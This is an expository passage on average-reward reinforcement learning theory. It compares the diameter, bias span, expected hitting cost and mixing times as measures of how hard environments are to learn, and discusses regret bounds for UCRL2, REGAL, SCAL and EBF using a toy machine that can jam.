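The two-state machine is too small for this theorem. With S = A = 10 and D = 20, the unavoidable loss in the hardest environment is at least 671 after a million steps. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) have since raised the lower bound's constant to 0.0200, and to as much as 0.0291 under stronger conditions, in *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They also warn against comparing it directly with the upper bound's constant of 34, because the upper bound holds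 with high probability, contains a logarithm and applies its constant to a different expression. The more important gap is that the upper bound grows with D and the lower bound with √D. Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound has the right dependence on both D and S.

The hard environments consist of S/2 blocks with two states each, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. In either state, every action moves the agent to the other state with probability q = 4/D, except that in one block a single action moves it from the state with reward 0 to the state with reward 1 with probability q + ε. Further actions link the blocks in a tree, so that the agent can travel between them. In an ordinary block the agent's average reward is 0.5 per step. In the block with the better action it can reach (q + ε)/(2q + ε), which is 0.524 if D = 40 and ε = 0.01.

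The agent has to find the special action, and Jaksch and colleagues sketch why this search leads to a large loss in the conference version of their paper. Telling a success probability of q + ε from one of q takes on the order of q/ε² tries, or 1,000 in the example. The agent has to test on the order of SA actions this way, and each try of an ordinary action adds on the order of ε/q to the loss. If ε is about √(qSA/T), the search takes up the whole run, and the total loss is on the order of T·ε/q = √(SAT/q), the same order as √(DSAT).

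This construction has little to do with recovering from mistakes. The agent cannot prevent its falls from the rewarding state, because every action there has the same effect. Trying an ordinary action does not lead to a worse state; it only gives a slightly lower chance of moving up. The diameter matters because the useful transitions are rare, so a small difference between actions takes a long time to detect, and missing it loses a lot of reward. The lower bound thus proves that environments with slow travel can be hard to learn, but not that they are hard because mistakes in them are hard to undo.

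### What the diameter ignores

D does not depend on rewards. If a Jammed machine yields a reward of 0.9 per step instead of 0, the loss from a jam drops from 10 units to 1, but D is still 10.

The diameter also counts journeys that the agent has no reason to make. Suppose the agent gains a third action when the machine is Working, searching the building. It earns a reward of 1 per step by searching, as it does by careful handling, and each step has probability 0.001 of leading to a storeroom with nothing useful in it. The agent also earns 1 in the storeroom and is back at the Working machine a step later. Finding the storeroom therefore makes no difference to its reward, and it still loses 10 units from a jam. But the slowest journey is now from Jammed to the storeroom, with 10 steps for the repair and 1,000 for the search, so D rises from 10 to 1,010. With S = A = 3, the UCRL2 bound falls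 below T only after about 970 billion steps, compared with 18 million before, and most of the increase comes from the diameter.

A place that is hard to enter raises D as much as one that is hard to leave. If the reckless action jammed the machine only one time in a thousand, the environment would be safer, but D would rise from 10 to 1,000, the time it takes to jam the machine on purpose. The ladder of Tuynman and colleagues has the same feature. The probability of a fall is 16ε/A^(S−1) per step, where ε is the accuracy required of the learner. With S = 11, A = 4 and ε = 0.01, the agent waits about 6.6 million steps for a fall and then needs 10 to climb back, so the wait makes up nearly all of the diameter of about 6.6 million.

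D can be infinite because of a state that the agent can never re-enter and would not want to. Examples are the machine with the extra state Boxed, which ends at the first action, and a grid world in Conserva and Rauber's collection where the agent unlocks a door that it cannot close. UCRL2's guarantee then gives no useful bound, and Jaksch and colleagues point out that the algorithm itself may never settle on an optimal policy. However long it runs, its optimistic model includes a small chance of reaching the unreachable state from anywhere and assigns the maximum reward for being there.

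The diameter D also depends on the number of states, S. With A actions, an agent can choose between at most A^k destinations in k deterministic steps, and Jaksch and colleagues show that D is always at least log_A S − 3, even with random transitions. A thousand equally good rooms in a row have a diameter of 999 if the agent moves one room at a time, so a large diameter may mean only that the environment is big.

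Conserva and Rauber checked how well D tracks the difficulty of learning in practice. They varied episodic grid worlds and compared D with the regret of a near-optimal agent tuned for each one. When they replaced the agent's action with a random one more often, D rose faster than regret. Moving to a chosen place became harder, but the choice of action also mattered less. When they enlarged the grid, D grew almost linearly and regret grew faster. In their tests without resets, UCRL2 had higher regret in environments with a larger diameter and in those where the value of the next state varied more. They conclude that D captures how hard it is to visit states, but not how hard it is to work out a good policy from the data.

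Measuring journeys in lost reward solves part of this problem. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) defines the maximum expected hitting cost, κ, which replaces the travel time in the definition of D with the sum of 1 − r over the steps of the journey. A step with the maximum reward adds nothing to the sum. When the reward in Jammed is 0.9, κ is 1. With the storeroom it is 10, because the 1,000 steps of searching add nothing. In both cases κ equals the loss from a jam. Dai proves that the UCRL2 bound still holds when D is replaced by the larger of κ and 1, without any change to the algorithm. The proof uses the same argument about travelling from s' to s'', but also counts the reward the agent collects on the way.

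However, κ is calculated by comparing each reward with the highest conceivable one, which may be more than the agent can sustain. If we halve every reward in the storeroom example, the agent loses 5 units to a jam. On the journey from Jammed to the storeroom, it now falls short of the highest conceivable reward by 10 units during the repair and 500 during the search, so κ is 510.

### Other diameters

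Bartlett and Tewari list two older variants of the diameter and propose a third. The three differ in which policy is followed and which state it must reach.

- The worst-policy diameter is the longest expected journey between two states under the worst policy for it.
- The optimal-policy diameter requires one policy for all journeys, and it must be a policy with optimal gain. Among such policies it takes the one whose longest journey is shortest.
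- The one-way diameter considers only journeys to the state with the highest optimal bias, each by its fastest policy.

The ordinary diameter is at most the optimal-policy diameter, which is at most the worst-policy diameter. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bias span is at most the one-way diameter, which is at most D.

The table compares them on four versions of the machine. In the version with wear, even careful handling jams the machine one time in a hundred. The next version adds a way to repair it that succeeds with probability 0.001.

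| Measure | Original machine | With wear | Wear and clumsy repair | Original with storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,010 |
| Worst-policy diameter | Infinite | 100 | 1,000 | Infinite |
| Optimal-policy diameter | Infinite | 100 | 100 | Infinite |
| One-way diameter | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The worst-policy diameter comes closest to measuring whether an agent will recover even if it makes no effort to. If it is finite, the agent eventually gets back to every state whatever it does, though the clumsy repair shows how incompetence can make this take longer. But the measure also includes the time taken to reach bad states. It is infinite for the original machine because a careful agent never jams it, even though avoiding the jam is not a defect.

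The optimal-policy diameter assumes that after a mistake the agent carries on acting optimally, without heading for any particular state. It includes journeys to bad states as well as journeys back to good ones, so it is small only if the optimal agent visits bad states often. If wear jammed the machine once in 10,000 careful steps instead of once in 100, the optimal-policy diameter would rise from 100 to 10,000, and the safer machine would appear less recoverable. The measure would be a sensible one for recovery if it included only journeys back to good states.

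The ordinary diameter measures how long it takes to return to the same state, while the one-way diameter measures how long it takes to return to the same rate of reward. The one-way diameter stays finite when the only unreachable states are ones the agent is better off leaving, such as Boxed or the room before the unlocked door. It is the best of the four measures for judging how long recovery takes.

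The one-way diameter has two weaknesses. First, rewards affect it only by determining which state is best, so it is still 10 when Jammed gives a reward of 0.9 and a jam reduces total reward by only 1 unit. Second, a tiny difference in rewards can change which state is best. In the storeroom example, the storeroom and Working tie as the best state, and the 10 in the table counts arrival at either. If careful handling and searching gave a reward of 0.999 instead of 1, the storeroom would be the best state by about 0.001 units of reward, and the one-way diameter would jump from 10 to 1,010.

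## The bias span, or how much reward a bad state costs

The bias span avoids both weaknesses of the one-way diameter because it counts lost reward instead of steps. It is the difference between the highest and the lowest optimal bias:

sp(h\*) = max over s of h\*(s) − min over s of h\*(s).

If a Jammed machine gives a reward of 0.9 per step, the bias span drops from 10 to 1. If a tiny difference in rewards makes the storeroom the best state, the span changes only from 10 to 9.99. In *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning*, Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues (2018) prefer the span to the diameter because it reflects the reward lost during recovery. The span does not detect traps, so these comparisons assume that the optimal gain is the same from every state.

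### Computing the bias span

For the machine, the optimality equation in Jammed is enough. With ρ\* = 1 it reads

1 + h\*(J) = p·h\*(W) + (1 − p)·h\*(J), so p·[h\*(W) − h\*(J)] = 1.

If we set h\*(W) to 0, then h\*(J) = −1/p. At p = 0.1, repair takes 10 steps on average and each step loses 1 unit of reward, so h\*(J) is −10 and the bias span is 10.

The loss is measured against the optimal gain, the highest average reward per step that an agent can sustain. In the version with wear, where even careful handling jams the machine one time in a hundred, the optimal gain is 100/110, or 0.909. Each step in Jammed therefore loses 0.909 units, and the bias span is 9.09.

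In larger environments, a computer can use relative value iteration. It starts with v = 0 in every state, applies the right-hand side of the optimality equation, and subtracts the result for one fixed reference state from all the others:

v_{n+1}(s) = (Lv_n)(s) − (Lv_n)(reference), where (Lv)(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + Σ p(s'|s,a) v(s') ].

The subtraction keeps the values from growing by about ρ\* per round, so they settle at h\* and the subtracted amount settles at ρ\*. If Working is the reference state, the value of Jammed after n rounds is the negative of the n-step loss calculated earlier, so it approaches −10.

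The usual rule is to stop when all values change by nearly the same amount in a round. This ensures a nearly optimal gain, but not an accurate span. With p = 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1, the procedure stops after about 2,300 rounds with a span of 900 instead of 1,000, even though its estimate of the gain was exact from the start.

Sometimes the values never settle. If an agent has to alternate between a state with a reward of 1 and a state with a reward of 0, the computed difference between their values flips between 1 and 0 forever, but the true difference is 0.5. Bartlett and Tewari use a textbook remedy in which the agent stays where it is with probability 1 − θ at each step and all rewards are multiplied by θ. This multiplies the gain by θ and leaves the bias unchanged. With θ = 0.5, the iteration finds the correct difference in the first round.

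The optimality equation can also have several solutions. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step by staying in either of two rooms and 0 for a step through the door. The equation then holds for any difference in bias between the rooms from −1 to 1. Staying put and always heading for the left room both have the optimal gain, but the first policy has a bias span of 0 and the second has a bias span of 1. The earlier definition through discounted values gives a span of 0, because an agent that stays put does equally well in either room.

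### Why the span cannot exceed the diameter

Bartlett and Tewari connect the bias to travel time. For any two states and any policy that leads from s₁ to s₂,

h\*(s₂) − h\*(s₁) ≤ ρ\* · (expected travel time from s₁ to s₂).

Their proof considers an agent that starts in s₁, travels to s₂ and acts optimally from there. The same idea gives a short proof from the optimality equation. A maximum is at least as large as each of its members, so for every action

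h\*(s) ≥ r(s,a) − ρ\* + Σ p(s'|s,a) h\*(s').

Applying this at each step of the journey, until the agent arrives in s₂, gives

h\*(s₁) ≥ E[ sum of (r − ρ\*) over the journey ] + h\*(s₂),

which rearranges to

h\*(s₂) − h\*(s₁) ≤ E[ sum of (ρ\* − r) over the journey ].

No reward is negative, so each term of the sum is at most ρ\*, and the sum is at most ρ\* times the number of steps. This proves the inequality. Now let s₂ be the state with the highest bias and s₁ the one with the lowest, and let the agent take the fastest route. Since ρ\* is at most 1,

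sp(h\*) ≤ ρ\* · (one-way diameter) ≤ one-way diameter ≤ D.

For the original machine, all four quantities equal 10. Bartlett and Tewari use a two-state example to show that these quantities can be arbitrarily far apart. In state 1, the agent earns 1 − α per step, and one of its two actions takes it to state 2 with probability ε. Once in state 2, it stays there forever and earns 1 per step. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave state 1 and earns 0.1 less on each than it would in state 2. The bias span is therefore 10, the one-way diameter is 100, and D is infinite because there is no way back to state 1.

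As printed, the example violates the theorem's assumption that the environment is weakly communicating, because the other action keeps the agent in state 1 forever. The example works if that action instead leaves state 1 with probability ε/2. The three values do not change, because the faster action is still better.

This environment has the same bias span as the machine, although the agent loses a tenth of its reward for 100 steps instead of all of it for 10. The span therefore doesn't show how long recovery takes, which matters if someone is waiting for it. The span also includes bad states that the agent cannot enter by mistake. If we remove the reckless action and deliver the machine Jammed, the span is still 10, but the agent cannot do any damage. For a single action, the span gives only an upper limit. The agent can lose at most sp(h\*), plus whatever reward it forgoes on the step itself.

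### Maximum expected hitting cost

The proof compares each reward r on the journey with ρ\*. Comparing r with 1, the highest possible reward, instead gives κ, the maximum expected hitting cost from the previous section. At each step, ρ\* − r ≤ 1 − r ≤ 1, so sp(h\*) ≤ κ ≤ D. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019), by Dai and Matthew Walter, credits Ronan Fruit with independently developing a similar concept.

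| Environment | Bias span | κ | One-way diameter | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| With wear | 9.09 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Jammed gives 0.9 per step | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| With storeroom, all rewards halved | 5 | 510 | 10 | 1,010 |
| Two-state example, repaired | 10 | 10 | 100 | Infinite |

κ measures loss less well than the span does, as the storeroom example shows. Its advantage is that UCRL2 benefits from a small κ without being given its value. Dai points out that an algorithm must be given an upper bound on the span in advance to benefit from it, although later work has relaxed this requirement.

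Using κ also extends UCRL2's guarantee to some environments with an infinite diameter, such as the machine with the extra state Boxed. The agent can never return to Boxed, but it can earn the maximum reward at every step while failing to get there, so κ is only 10. If all rewards are halved, every such step adds 0.5 to the cost, and κ becomes infinite while the bias span drops to 5. According to Dai, κ can be finite when D is infinite only if the optimal gain equals the highest possible reward.

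### REGAL's penalty on large spans

In UCRL2, each step adds an error of up to d times the range of values in the optimistic model, where d is the width of the confidence set. That range can be as large as D. Bartlett and Tewari designed REGAL to keep it small. Among all plausible models M, REGAL chooses the one with the highest

ρ\*(M) − C·sp(h\*(M)),

where C is the weight of the penalty.

A large span is often a sign that a model is too optimistic. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step in the states it knows. One plausible model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance per step of entering a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. This model has a gain of 1, so UCRL2 chooses it over a model without such a state. But an agent in a known state takes 1,000 steps on average to reach the new state and gets 0.5 less reward on each of them, so the model's bias span is 500. With C = 0.01, its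 score is 1 − 0.01 × 500 = −4, compared with 0.5 for a model where all states are equally good.

The penalty works because the true model is also a candidate, as long as the confidence set contains it. The chosen model, with gain ρ_k and bias h_k, must therefore score at least as well:

ρ_k − C·sp(h_k) ≥ ρ\* − C·sp(h\*).

The agent's loss per step is then at most about d·sp(h_k) − C·sp(h_k) + C·sp(h\*), where the first term comes from estimation error. If C matches the average d, the first two terms cancel, leaving C·sp(h\*). Over T steps this adds up to a regret of order sp(h\*)·S·√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is UCRL2's bound with the bias span in place of the diameter, and it holds in every weakly communicating environment.

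However, nobody can run REGAL in this form, because the right C depends on the average estimation error over the coming episode, and hence on actions the agent has not yet taken. Bartlett and Tewari offer two variants. REGAL.C requires the user to supply an upper limit H on the span and excludes all models above it, which gives a regret bound of order H·S·√(AT). REGAL.D works without H. It assumes a length for the episode, doubles that length whenever it proves too short, and sets C to match. Its regret bound is larger by a factor of √S.

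*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) identifies an error in the proof for REGAL.D. The proof uses an upper limit on the length of each stretch of steps, which is valid only if a certain quantity cannot be negative. In REGAL.D that quantity can be negative, so the proof needs a lower limit instead, and the only one available is too weak to give a useful bound. Ending episodes by a different rule doesn't easily help, because a term proportional to the number of episodes could then dominate the regret. The paper conjectures that a penalty on the span may not be enough to learn in environments with an infinite diameter.

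### SCAL and the price of a wrong limit

Nobody knows an efficient way to carry out REGAL.C's search. Fruit and colleagues suspect that the search may not even have a well-defined answer, because some of the models may lack a single optimal gain. Their algorithm, SCAL, keeps all plausible models and restricts the policies instead. It looks for the highest gain among policies that have the same gain from every state and a bias span of at most c.

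To do this, SCAL changes one step of value iteration. After each round, it lowers any value that is more than c above the lowest one:

new v(s) = min{ (Lv)(s), c + min over x of (Lv)(x) }.

Two small changes to the plausible models ensure that this procedure converges to a usable policy. Every action gets a tiny chance of leading to one fixed state, and every reward may be as low as 0. If c is at least 1 and at least as large as the true span, the regret of SCAL is of order c·√(ΓSAT), up to logarithms and smaller terms. Here Γ is the largest number of states a single action can lead to, which is at most S and often much smaller.

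Fruit and colleagues first compared SCAL with a version of UCRL2 in an environment with three states, where the agent has a choice in only one. There, it can try to reach a state that is hard to reach and not worth reaching. A parameter q controls how hard that state is to reach, so that the diameter D is about 1/q while the bias span stays close to 1. The UCRL2 version's regret after 25 million steps grew in proportion to 1/q. With q = 0.005, which gives a diameter of about 200, SCAL had lower regret than the UCRL2 version for every c they tried, and the lowest regret for the smallest c. With q = 0, the diameter is infinite, and the UCRL2 version kept losing reward at a constant rate while SCAL soon found the optimal policy. In these tests, Fruit and colleagues left out the tiny chance of moving to a fixed state because SCAL converged without it.

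The larger test of SCAL is Knight Quest, a game with 360 states and 8 actions. A knight has to mine gold, buy a key and reach a princess without meeting a dragon. The knight can also buy armour, which protects against the dragon but makes half of all moves fail and mining succeed only 1 percent of the time. The diameter is about 250, which is the expected number of steps to get from wearing armour without gold to standing beside the princess with armour, key and gold. The optimal policy never buys armour, and the bias span is only about 3.28. Over 400 million steps, SCAL had much lower regret than the UCRL2 version.

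The bias span in Knight Quest is low partly because of the scale of the rewards. Death gives −20, a rescue 20 and an ordinary step −1, and Fruit and colleagues rescale these to lie between 0 and 1. If −20 becomes 0 and 20 becomes 1, an ordinary step gives 0.475, just below the optimal gain of about 0.5, so a delay of 100 steps loses only about 2.5 units of reward. On the original scale, the same bias span would be about 131. Bias spans can therefore be compared between environments only if a unit of reward means the same in each. This restriction does not apply to the diameter.

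SCAL also depends on the user choosing c well. Fruit and colleagues warn that if c is below the true span, SCAL settles on the best policy that respects the limit, which can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. In the machine example, the agent has no choice while the machine is Jammed, so the bias span of any policy with a single gain ρ is 10ρ. A limit of c = 5 therefore rules out every policy with a gain above 0.5. The best remaining policy handles the machine recklessly one time in ten, which halves its gain. Its span is lower because an agent that already collects less reward loses less during a jam. A low bias span is a good sign in the optimal policy, but making an agent reduce the span of its own policy can make it cause more damage.

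### EBF and the disputed lower bound

The bounds for REGAL and SCAL grow in proportion to the span. Zhang and Ji (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, improved this to its square root with an algorithm called EBF. It too needs an upper limit H on the span. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most

490·√(SAHT · log(40·S²A²T·log(T)/δ)),

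provided that S, A and H are at least 20 and T is large enough.

EBF estimates differences in bias from the agent's own trips between states. If the agent acts optimally, the sum of ρ\* − r on the way from s to s' is on average exactly h\*(s') − h\*(s). Each repair of the machine therefore gives one measurement of the reward lost to a jam. These measurements have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 9.5, so the average of 100 of them has a standard error of about 1. EBF allows for the learning agent's suboptimal actions, and it discards models whose bias differences differ too much from these estimates.

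Because of the large constant, EBF's guarantee is not always much stronger in practice. With S = A = H = D = 20 and δ = 0.05, its bound falls below the trivial limit of T after about 90 billion steps, if the theorem applies by then, and UCRL2's after about 105 billion. If D were 200 and the span limit still 20, UCRL2's bound would take about 12 trillion steps to fall below T, while EBF's would take no more than before. But Zhang and Ji concede that EBF is hard to implement efficiently, because one of its constraints makes the optimisation problem non-convex.

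Zhang and Ji's bound also contradicts a claim in Bartlett and Tewari's REGAL paper, which sketches a proof that every algorithm must have regret of order (one-way diameter)·√(SAT) in some environment. The span is at most the one-way diameter, so Zhang and Ji's bound implies that regret of order √(one-way diameter)·√(SAT) is achievable for large T, up to logarithms.

Osband and Van Roy had already disputed the claim in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The claim relies on environments where the agent earns 1 per step in a good state and 0 in a bad one, and where one action in the good state makes a fall into the bad state slightly less likely. After a fall, the agent spends about as many steps in the bad state as the one-way diameter, and loses about 1 unit of reward on each. Osband and Van Roy suggest that the proof sketch counts this loss twice, once when the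 agent chooses the worse action and again during the steps after a fall. A simpler problem is that, with the probabilities Bartlett and Tewari choose, finding the better action takes on the order of (one-way diameter)²·T tries, but the run lasts only T steps.

Osband and Van Roy worked through the argument and obtained only the square root of the one-way diameter. They conjectured that some algorithm could match the √(DSAT) lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues, up to logarithmic factors. Zhang and Ji gave such an algorithm for large T, and the agent does not need to know D.

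The √(DSAT) lower bound does not show whether the diameter or the bias span causes the regret, because the two are equal up to a constant factor in the environments used to prove it, as Fruit and colleagues note. The same is true of the newer construction by Shihab and colleagues, where the span is about a quarter of the diameter when D is large. EBF's bound does distinguish them, since it shows that a large diameter does not force large regret on an agent that knows the span is small.

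The lowest of the improved constants from the previous section, 0.0152, requires only 5 actions and 24 states, while the highest requires at least 100 of each. When Shihab and colleagues simulated three of their hard environments, the guaranteed minimum regret was 0.3 to 2.2 percent of the regret they observed, so the constants are of little use for predicting losses.

### Testing span against diameter

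In August 2026, Shihab and colleagues also published simulations that vary the span and the diameter separately. Their optimistic learner caps its values similarly to SCAL, using either the true span or the diameter as the cap. They call the planner a heuristic because nobody has proved that this simple form of capping keeps the agent optimistic or even converges. The learner also knows in advance which transitions are possible. The results therefore do not test SCAL, UCRL2 or any other published algorithm.

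One experiment used environments with a bias span of 0 and diameters from 6.25 to 25. With a span of 0, all states are equally good, so a wrong action loses reward only on that step. Over 20,000 steps and 12 runs, average regret with the span cap was 2,003 at the smallest diameter and 2,088 at the largest. Regret changed by −5.9 per additional unit of diameter, with a 95 percent interval of ±17.0. In a variant with wider, UCRL2-style confidence sets, the change was +6.8 ± 16.5.

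These intervals are wide, and Shihab and colleagues stress that they do not prove the slope to be zero. Across the whole range, they allow regret to rise by about 200 units with the span cap and 440 with the UCRL2-style sets. But growth with √D would have doubled regret to about 4,000, which the data rule out for these environments. The flat result for the UCRL2-style variant also indicates that a learner doesn't need to know the span for the diameter to be harmless here.

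A second experiment compared four kinds of environment, each tested with 10 states and 5 actions and again with 20 states and 8 actions. The table shows regret averaged over both sizes and several run lengths, for the learner with the tighter of two kinds of confidence set.

| Environment | D | Bias span | Regret, span cap | Regret, diameter cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.5 and 47.5 | 0 and 0 | 16,484 | 16,757 |
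| Hub | 1,540.5 and 2,156.6 | 0 and 0 | 17,007 | 16,712 |
| Funnel | 22.5 and 47.5 | 1 and 2.25 | 5,301 | 5,301 |
| Corridor | 18.6 and 31.1 | 5.25 and 8.78 | 22,248 | 28,488 |

The hub's diameter is at least 45 times the baseline's, but its regret is nearly the same. This is stronger evidence against the diameter than the first experiment, although the two environments also differ in layout. The funnel is a problem for the span because it has a larger span than the baseline but less than a third of the regret. The funnel and the baseline have the same transitions and differ only in their rewards, so something about the rewards other than the span must affect how much the learner loses. A cap at the true span made a clear difference only in the corridor.

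Shihab and colleagues then kept the corridor's transitions and its diameter of 27.3 fixed and changed the rewards so that the bias span fell from about 10.9 to 2.0. Over 40,000 steps and 24 runs, regret fell from 6,597 to 1,425 with the span cap and from 11,703 to 3,729 with the diameter cap. Regret therefore fell with the span even when the learner did not use the span, and the constant diameter cannot explain the change. Part of the fall may be due to the scale of the rewards, because smaller differences in reward reduce both the span and the regret from any given mistake.

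In the corridor, using the diameter in place of an unknown span multiplied regret by 1.77 when the diameter was 2.5 times the span, and by 2.62 when it was 13.4 times the span. The simultaneous 95 percent intervals for these ratios are at most ±0.04. A square-root curve fits the ratios better than a straight line, as the theory for large T suggests, but regret rose more slowly than √(D/sp(h\*)), which goes from 1.6 to 3.7.

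The simulations give good reason to doubt that a large diameter by itself causes large losses, at least in small environments like these. The evidence that the span predicts losses is weaker, because regret clearly followed the span only in the corridor, and the funnel is a counterexample to the simple rule that a larger span means a larger loss.

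## Mixing time and hitting time

The diameter and the bias span both describe an agent that acts well after a mistake. Many older results in reinforcement learning theory rely instead on the mixing time, which measures how long the starting state continues to matter under a given policy, good or bad.

### The mixing time of one policy

An agent that follows a fixed policy usually ends up spending a fixed share of its time in each state, wherever it started. These shares form the policy's stationary distribution, μ. If P^t(s'|s) is the probability that the agent is in s' after t steps from s, the policy's mixing time is the smallest t ≥ 1 for which

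Σ over s' of |P^t(s'|s) − μ(s')| ≤ 1/2 for every starting state s.

The cutoff of 1/2 is a convention. It means the probability of being in any set of states is within 1/4 of its long-run value.

An agent that is always careful with the machine eventually reaches Working and stays there. If it starts in Jammed, it is still there after t steps with probability 0.9^t, so the distance is 2·0.9^t. This first drops below 1/2 at t = 14, which is the mixing time of the careful policy.

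A reckless agent jams the machine after every repair, so it spends 10/11 of its time in Jammed. After one step, the probability that it is in Jammed is 1 if it started in Working and 0.9 if it started in Jammed. Both probabilities are close to 10/11, so the reckless policy has a mixing time of 1, although it earns only 1/11 per step.

The mixing time is still a good measure of how soon an agent's experience becomes representative, so a policy with a short mixing time is easy to evaluate even if it performs very badly. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration* (Ortner, 2018) shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy's average reward over n steps is within √(9·t_mix·log(2/δ)/(2n)) of its gain, apart from noise in the rewards. With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, this margin is 0.15 for the careful policy and 0.04 for the reckless one.

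### The worst mixing time over all policies

The uniform mixing time is the longest mixing time of any policy that picks a fixed action in each state. It is 14 for the machine. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, note that the definition requires a unichain environment, though a policy need not visit every state. This requirement excludes traps, but also harmless environments such as the two rooms with an open door between them.

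The table shows what happens to the machine as the repair probability changes.

| Repair probability p | Careful policy mixes in | Reckless policy mixes in | Gain of the reckless policy | Reward lost to one jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | Never | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 step | 70 steps | 0.497 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 14 steps | 1 step | 0.091 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,386 steps | 1 step | 0.001 | 1,000 |
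| 0 | No single limit | 1 step | 0 | Grows with T |

With p = 1, every repair succeeds at once, and a jam reduces reward by just 1 unit. But a reckless agent then alternates between Working and Jammed forever. Its starting state determines its state at every later step, so the policy never mixes and the uniform mixing time is infinite. Mixing is slow even when the alternation is imperfect. With p = 0.99, the uniform mixing time is 70, five times as long as with p = 0.1, although a jam reduces reward by only about a tenth as much.

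The opposite failure occurs at p = 0. The careful policy has two possible long-run outcomes, so the usual definition of mixing time does not apply. Tuynman and colleagues give a version that compares each starting state with its own long-run distribution. In the irreparable machine, a careful agent stays where it is and a reckless one reaches Jammed after one step, so both policies reach their long-run distributions within one step. If we consider only policies that take a fixed action in each state, this permanent trap has a mixing time of 1, the lowest possible value.

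If policies may choose at random, the worst mixing time is infinite. An agent that is reckless once in a million steps takes about 1.4 million steps to settle in Jammed, and this time grows without limit the less often the agent is reckless. This version therefore cannot be used to look for traps. That does not affect the results of Tuynman and colleagues, who consider only weakly communicating environments, which have no traps.

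### The return mixing time

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) uses a mixing time based on reward. The ε-return mixing time of an optimal policy is the number of steps until its average reward over those steps is within ε of the optimal gain. The rationale is that a learner cannot expect to approach the optimal average reward sooner than an agent that already knows the optimal policy.

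An agent that starts with a Jammed machine loses 10 units of reward on average before the repair succeeds. Averaged over 1,000 steps, that loss is 0.01 per step, so the 0.01-return mixing time is 1,000. If Jammed gives a reward of 0.9 per step, the loss is 1 unit and the return mixing time drops to 100, while the ordinary mixing time stays at 14. With p = 1, the return mixing time is also 100, and the reckless policy's alternation does not affect it.

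This quantity is closely tied to the bias span. Over n steps from state s, an optimal policy with bias h\* earns on average

nρ\* + h\*(s) − E[h\*(state after n steps)].

The two bias terms differ by at most sp(h\*), so the average reward over n steps is within sp(h\*)/n of ρ\*. The return mixing time is therefore at most sp(h\*)/ε, rounded up. Jaksch and colleagues point out that it can be about D/ε, as it is for the machine. The return mixing time depends on ε, so it is not a fixed property of the environment. Dividing ε by ten can make it ten times as long for the same jam.

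Kearns and Singh's algorithm E3 and its successor R-MAX, by Brafman and Tennenholtz, reach nearly optimal average reward in a number of steps polynomial in the return mixing time, S, A, 1/ε and 1/δ. Both need the return mixing time as an input. A user who doesn't know it can try 1, 2, 3 and so on, but can't tell when to stop. Jaksch and colleagues explain that the guess then grows without limit and the guarantee becomes exponential in the true value. They also calculate that these guarantees imply regret of order T^(2/3) at best, compared with √T for UCRL2.

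### Hitting time

In probability theory, the hitting time of a state is the number of steps until the agent first reaches it. The diameter is based on such times. In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes*, Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2019) instead use the term for the largest value of 1/μ(s) over all policies and states, which is the longest average interval between visits to the same state. This value is finite only in an ergodic environment, so Wei and colleagues assume ergodicity, which excludes the original machine.

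In the version with wear, where careful handling jams the machine one time in a hundred, the agent spends 1/11 of its time in Jammed if it is careful and 1/11 in Working if it is reckless. The hitting time is 11 either way. If wear jams the machine only once in 10,000 careful steps, the hitting time rises to 1,001. Like the worst-policy diameter, this measure makes an environment look worse when accidents are rarer.

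Wei and colleagues also use a distribution mismatch coefficient, which largely avoids this problem. It is the largest value, over all policies, of Σ μ\*(s)/μ(s), where μ is the policy's stationary distribution and μ\* is that of the optimal policy, so states that the optimal policy rarely visits have little weight. The coefficient is 10.1 for the first worn machine and 11.0 for the safer one. In both cases the reckless policy gives the maximum because it spends so little time in Working. The coefficient still describes how badly an agent can behave rather than how well it can recover.

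### How mixing time relates to span and diameter

A short mixing time implies a small bias span. Wang, Wang and Yang (2022) proved in *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP* that the span is at most 8 times the uniform mixing time, and Zurek and Chen reduced the factor to 3.

The argument compares two agents that follow the optimal policy from different states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the difference in their expected rewards at any step is at most half the distance between their state distributions. Over the first t_mix steps, the total difference is at most t_mix. By then each agent is within 1/2 of the stationary distribution, so they are within 1 of each other, and the difference in reward is at most 1/2 per step. It halves again with every further t_mix steps. The total is at most

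t_mix·(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2·t_mix,

slightly better than the published factor. For the machine this gives 28, and the true span is 10. The argument uses only the optimal policy's mixing time, so the uniform mixing time includes information about bad policies that the bound does not need.

The span gives no upper bound on the mixing time. If Jammed gave the same reward as Working, the span would be 0 and the mixing time would still be 14. With p = 1, the span is 1 and the uniform mixing time is infinite.

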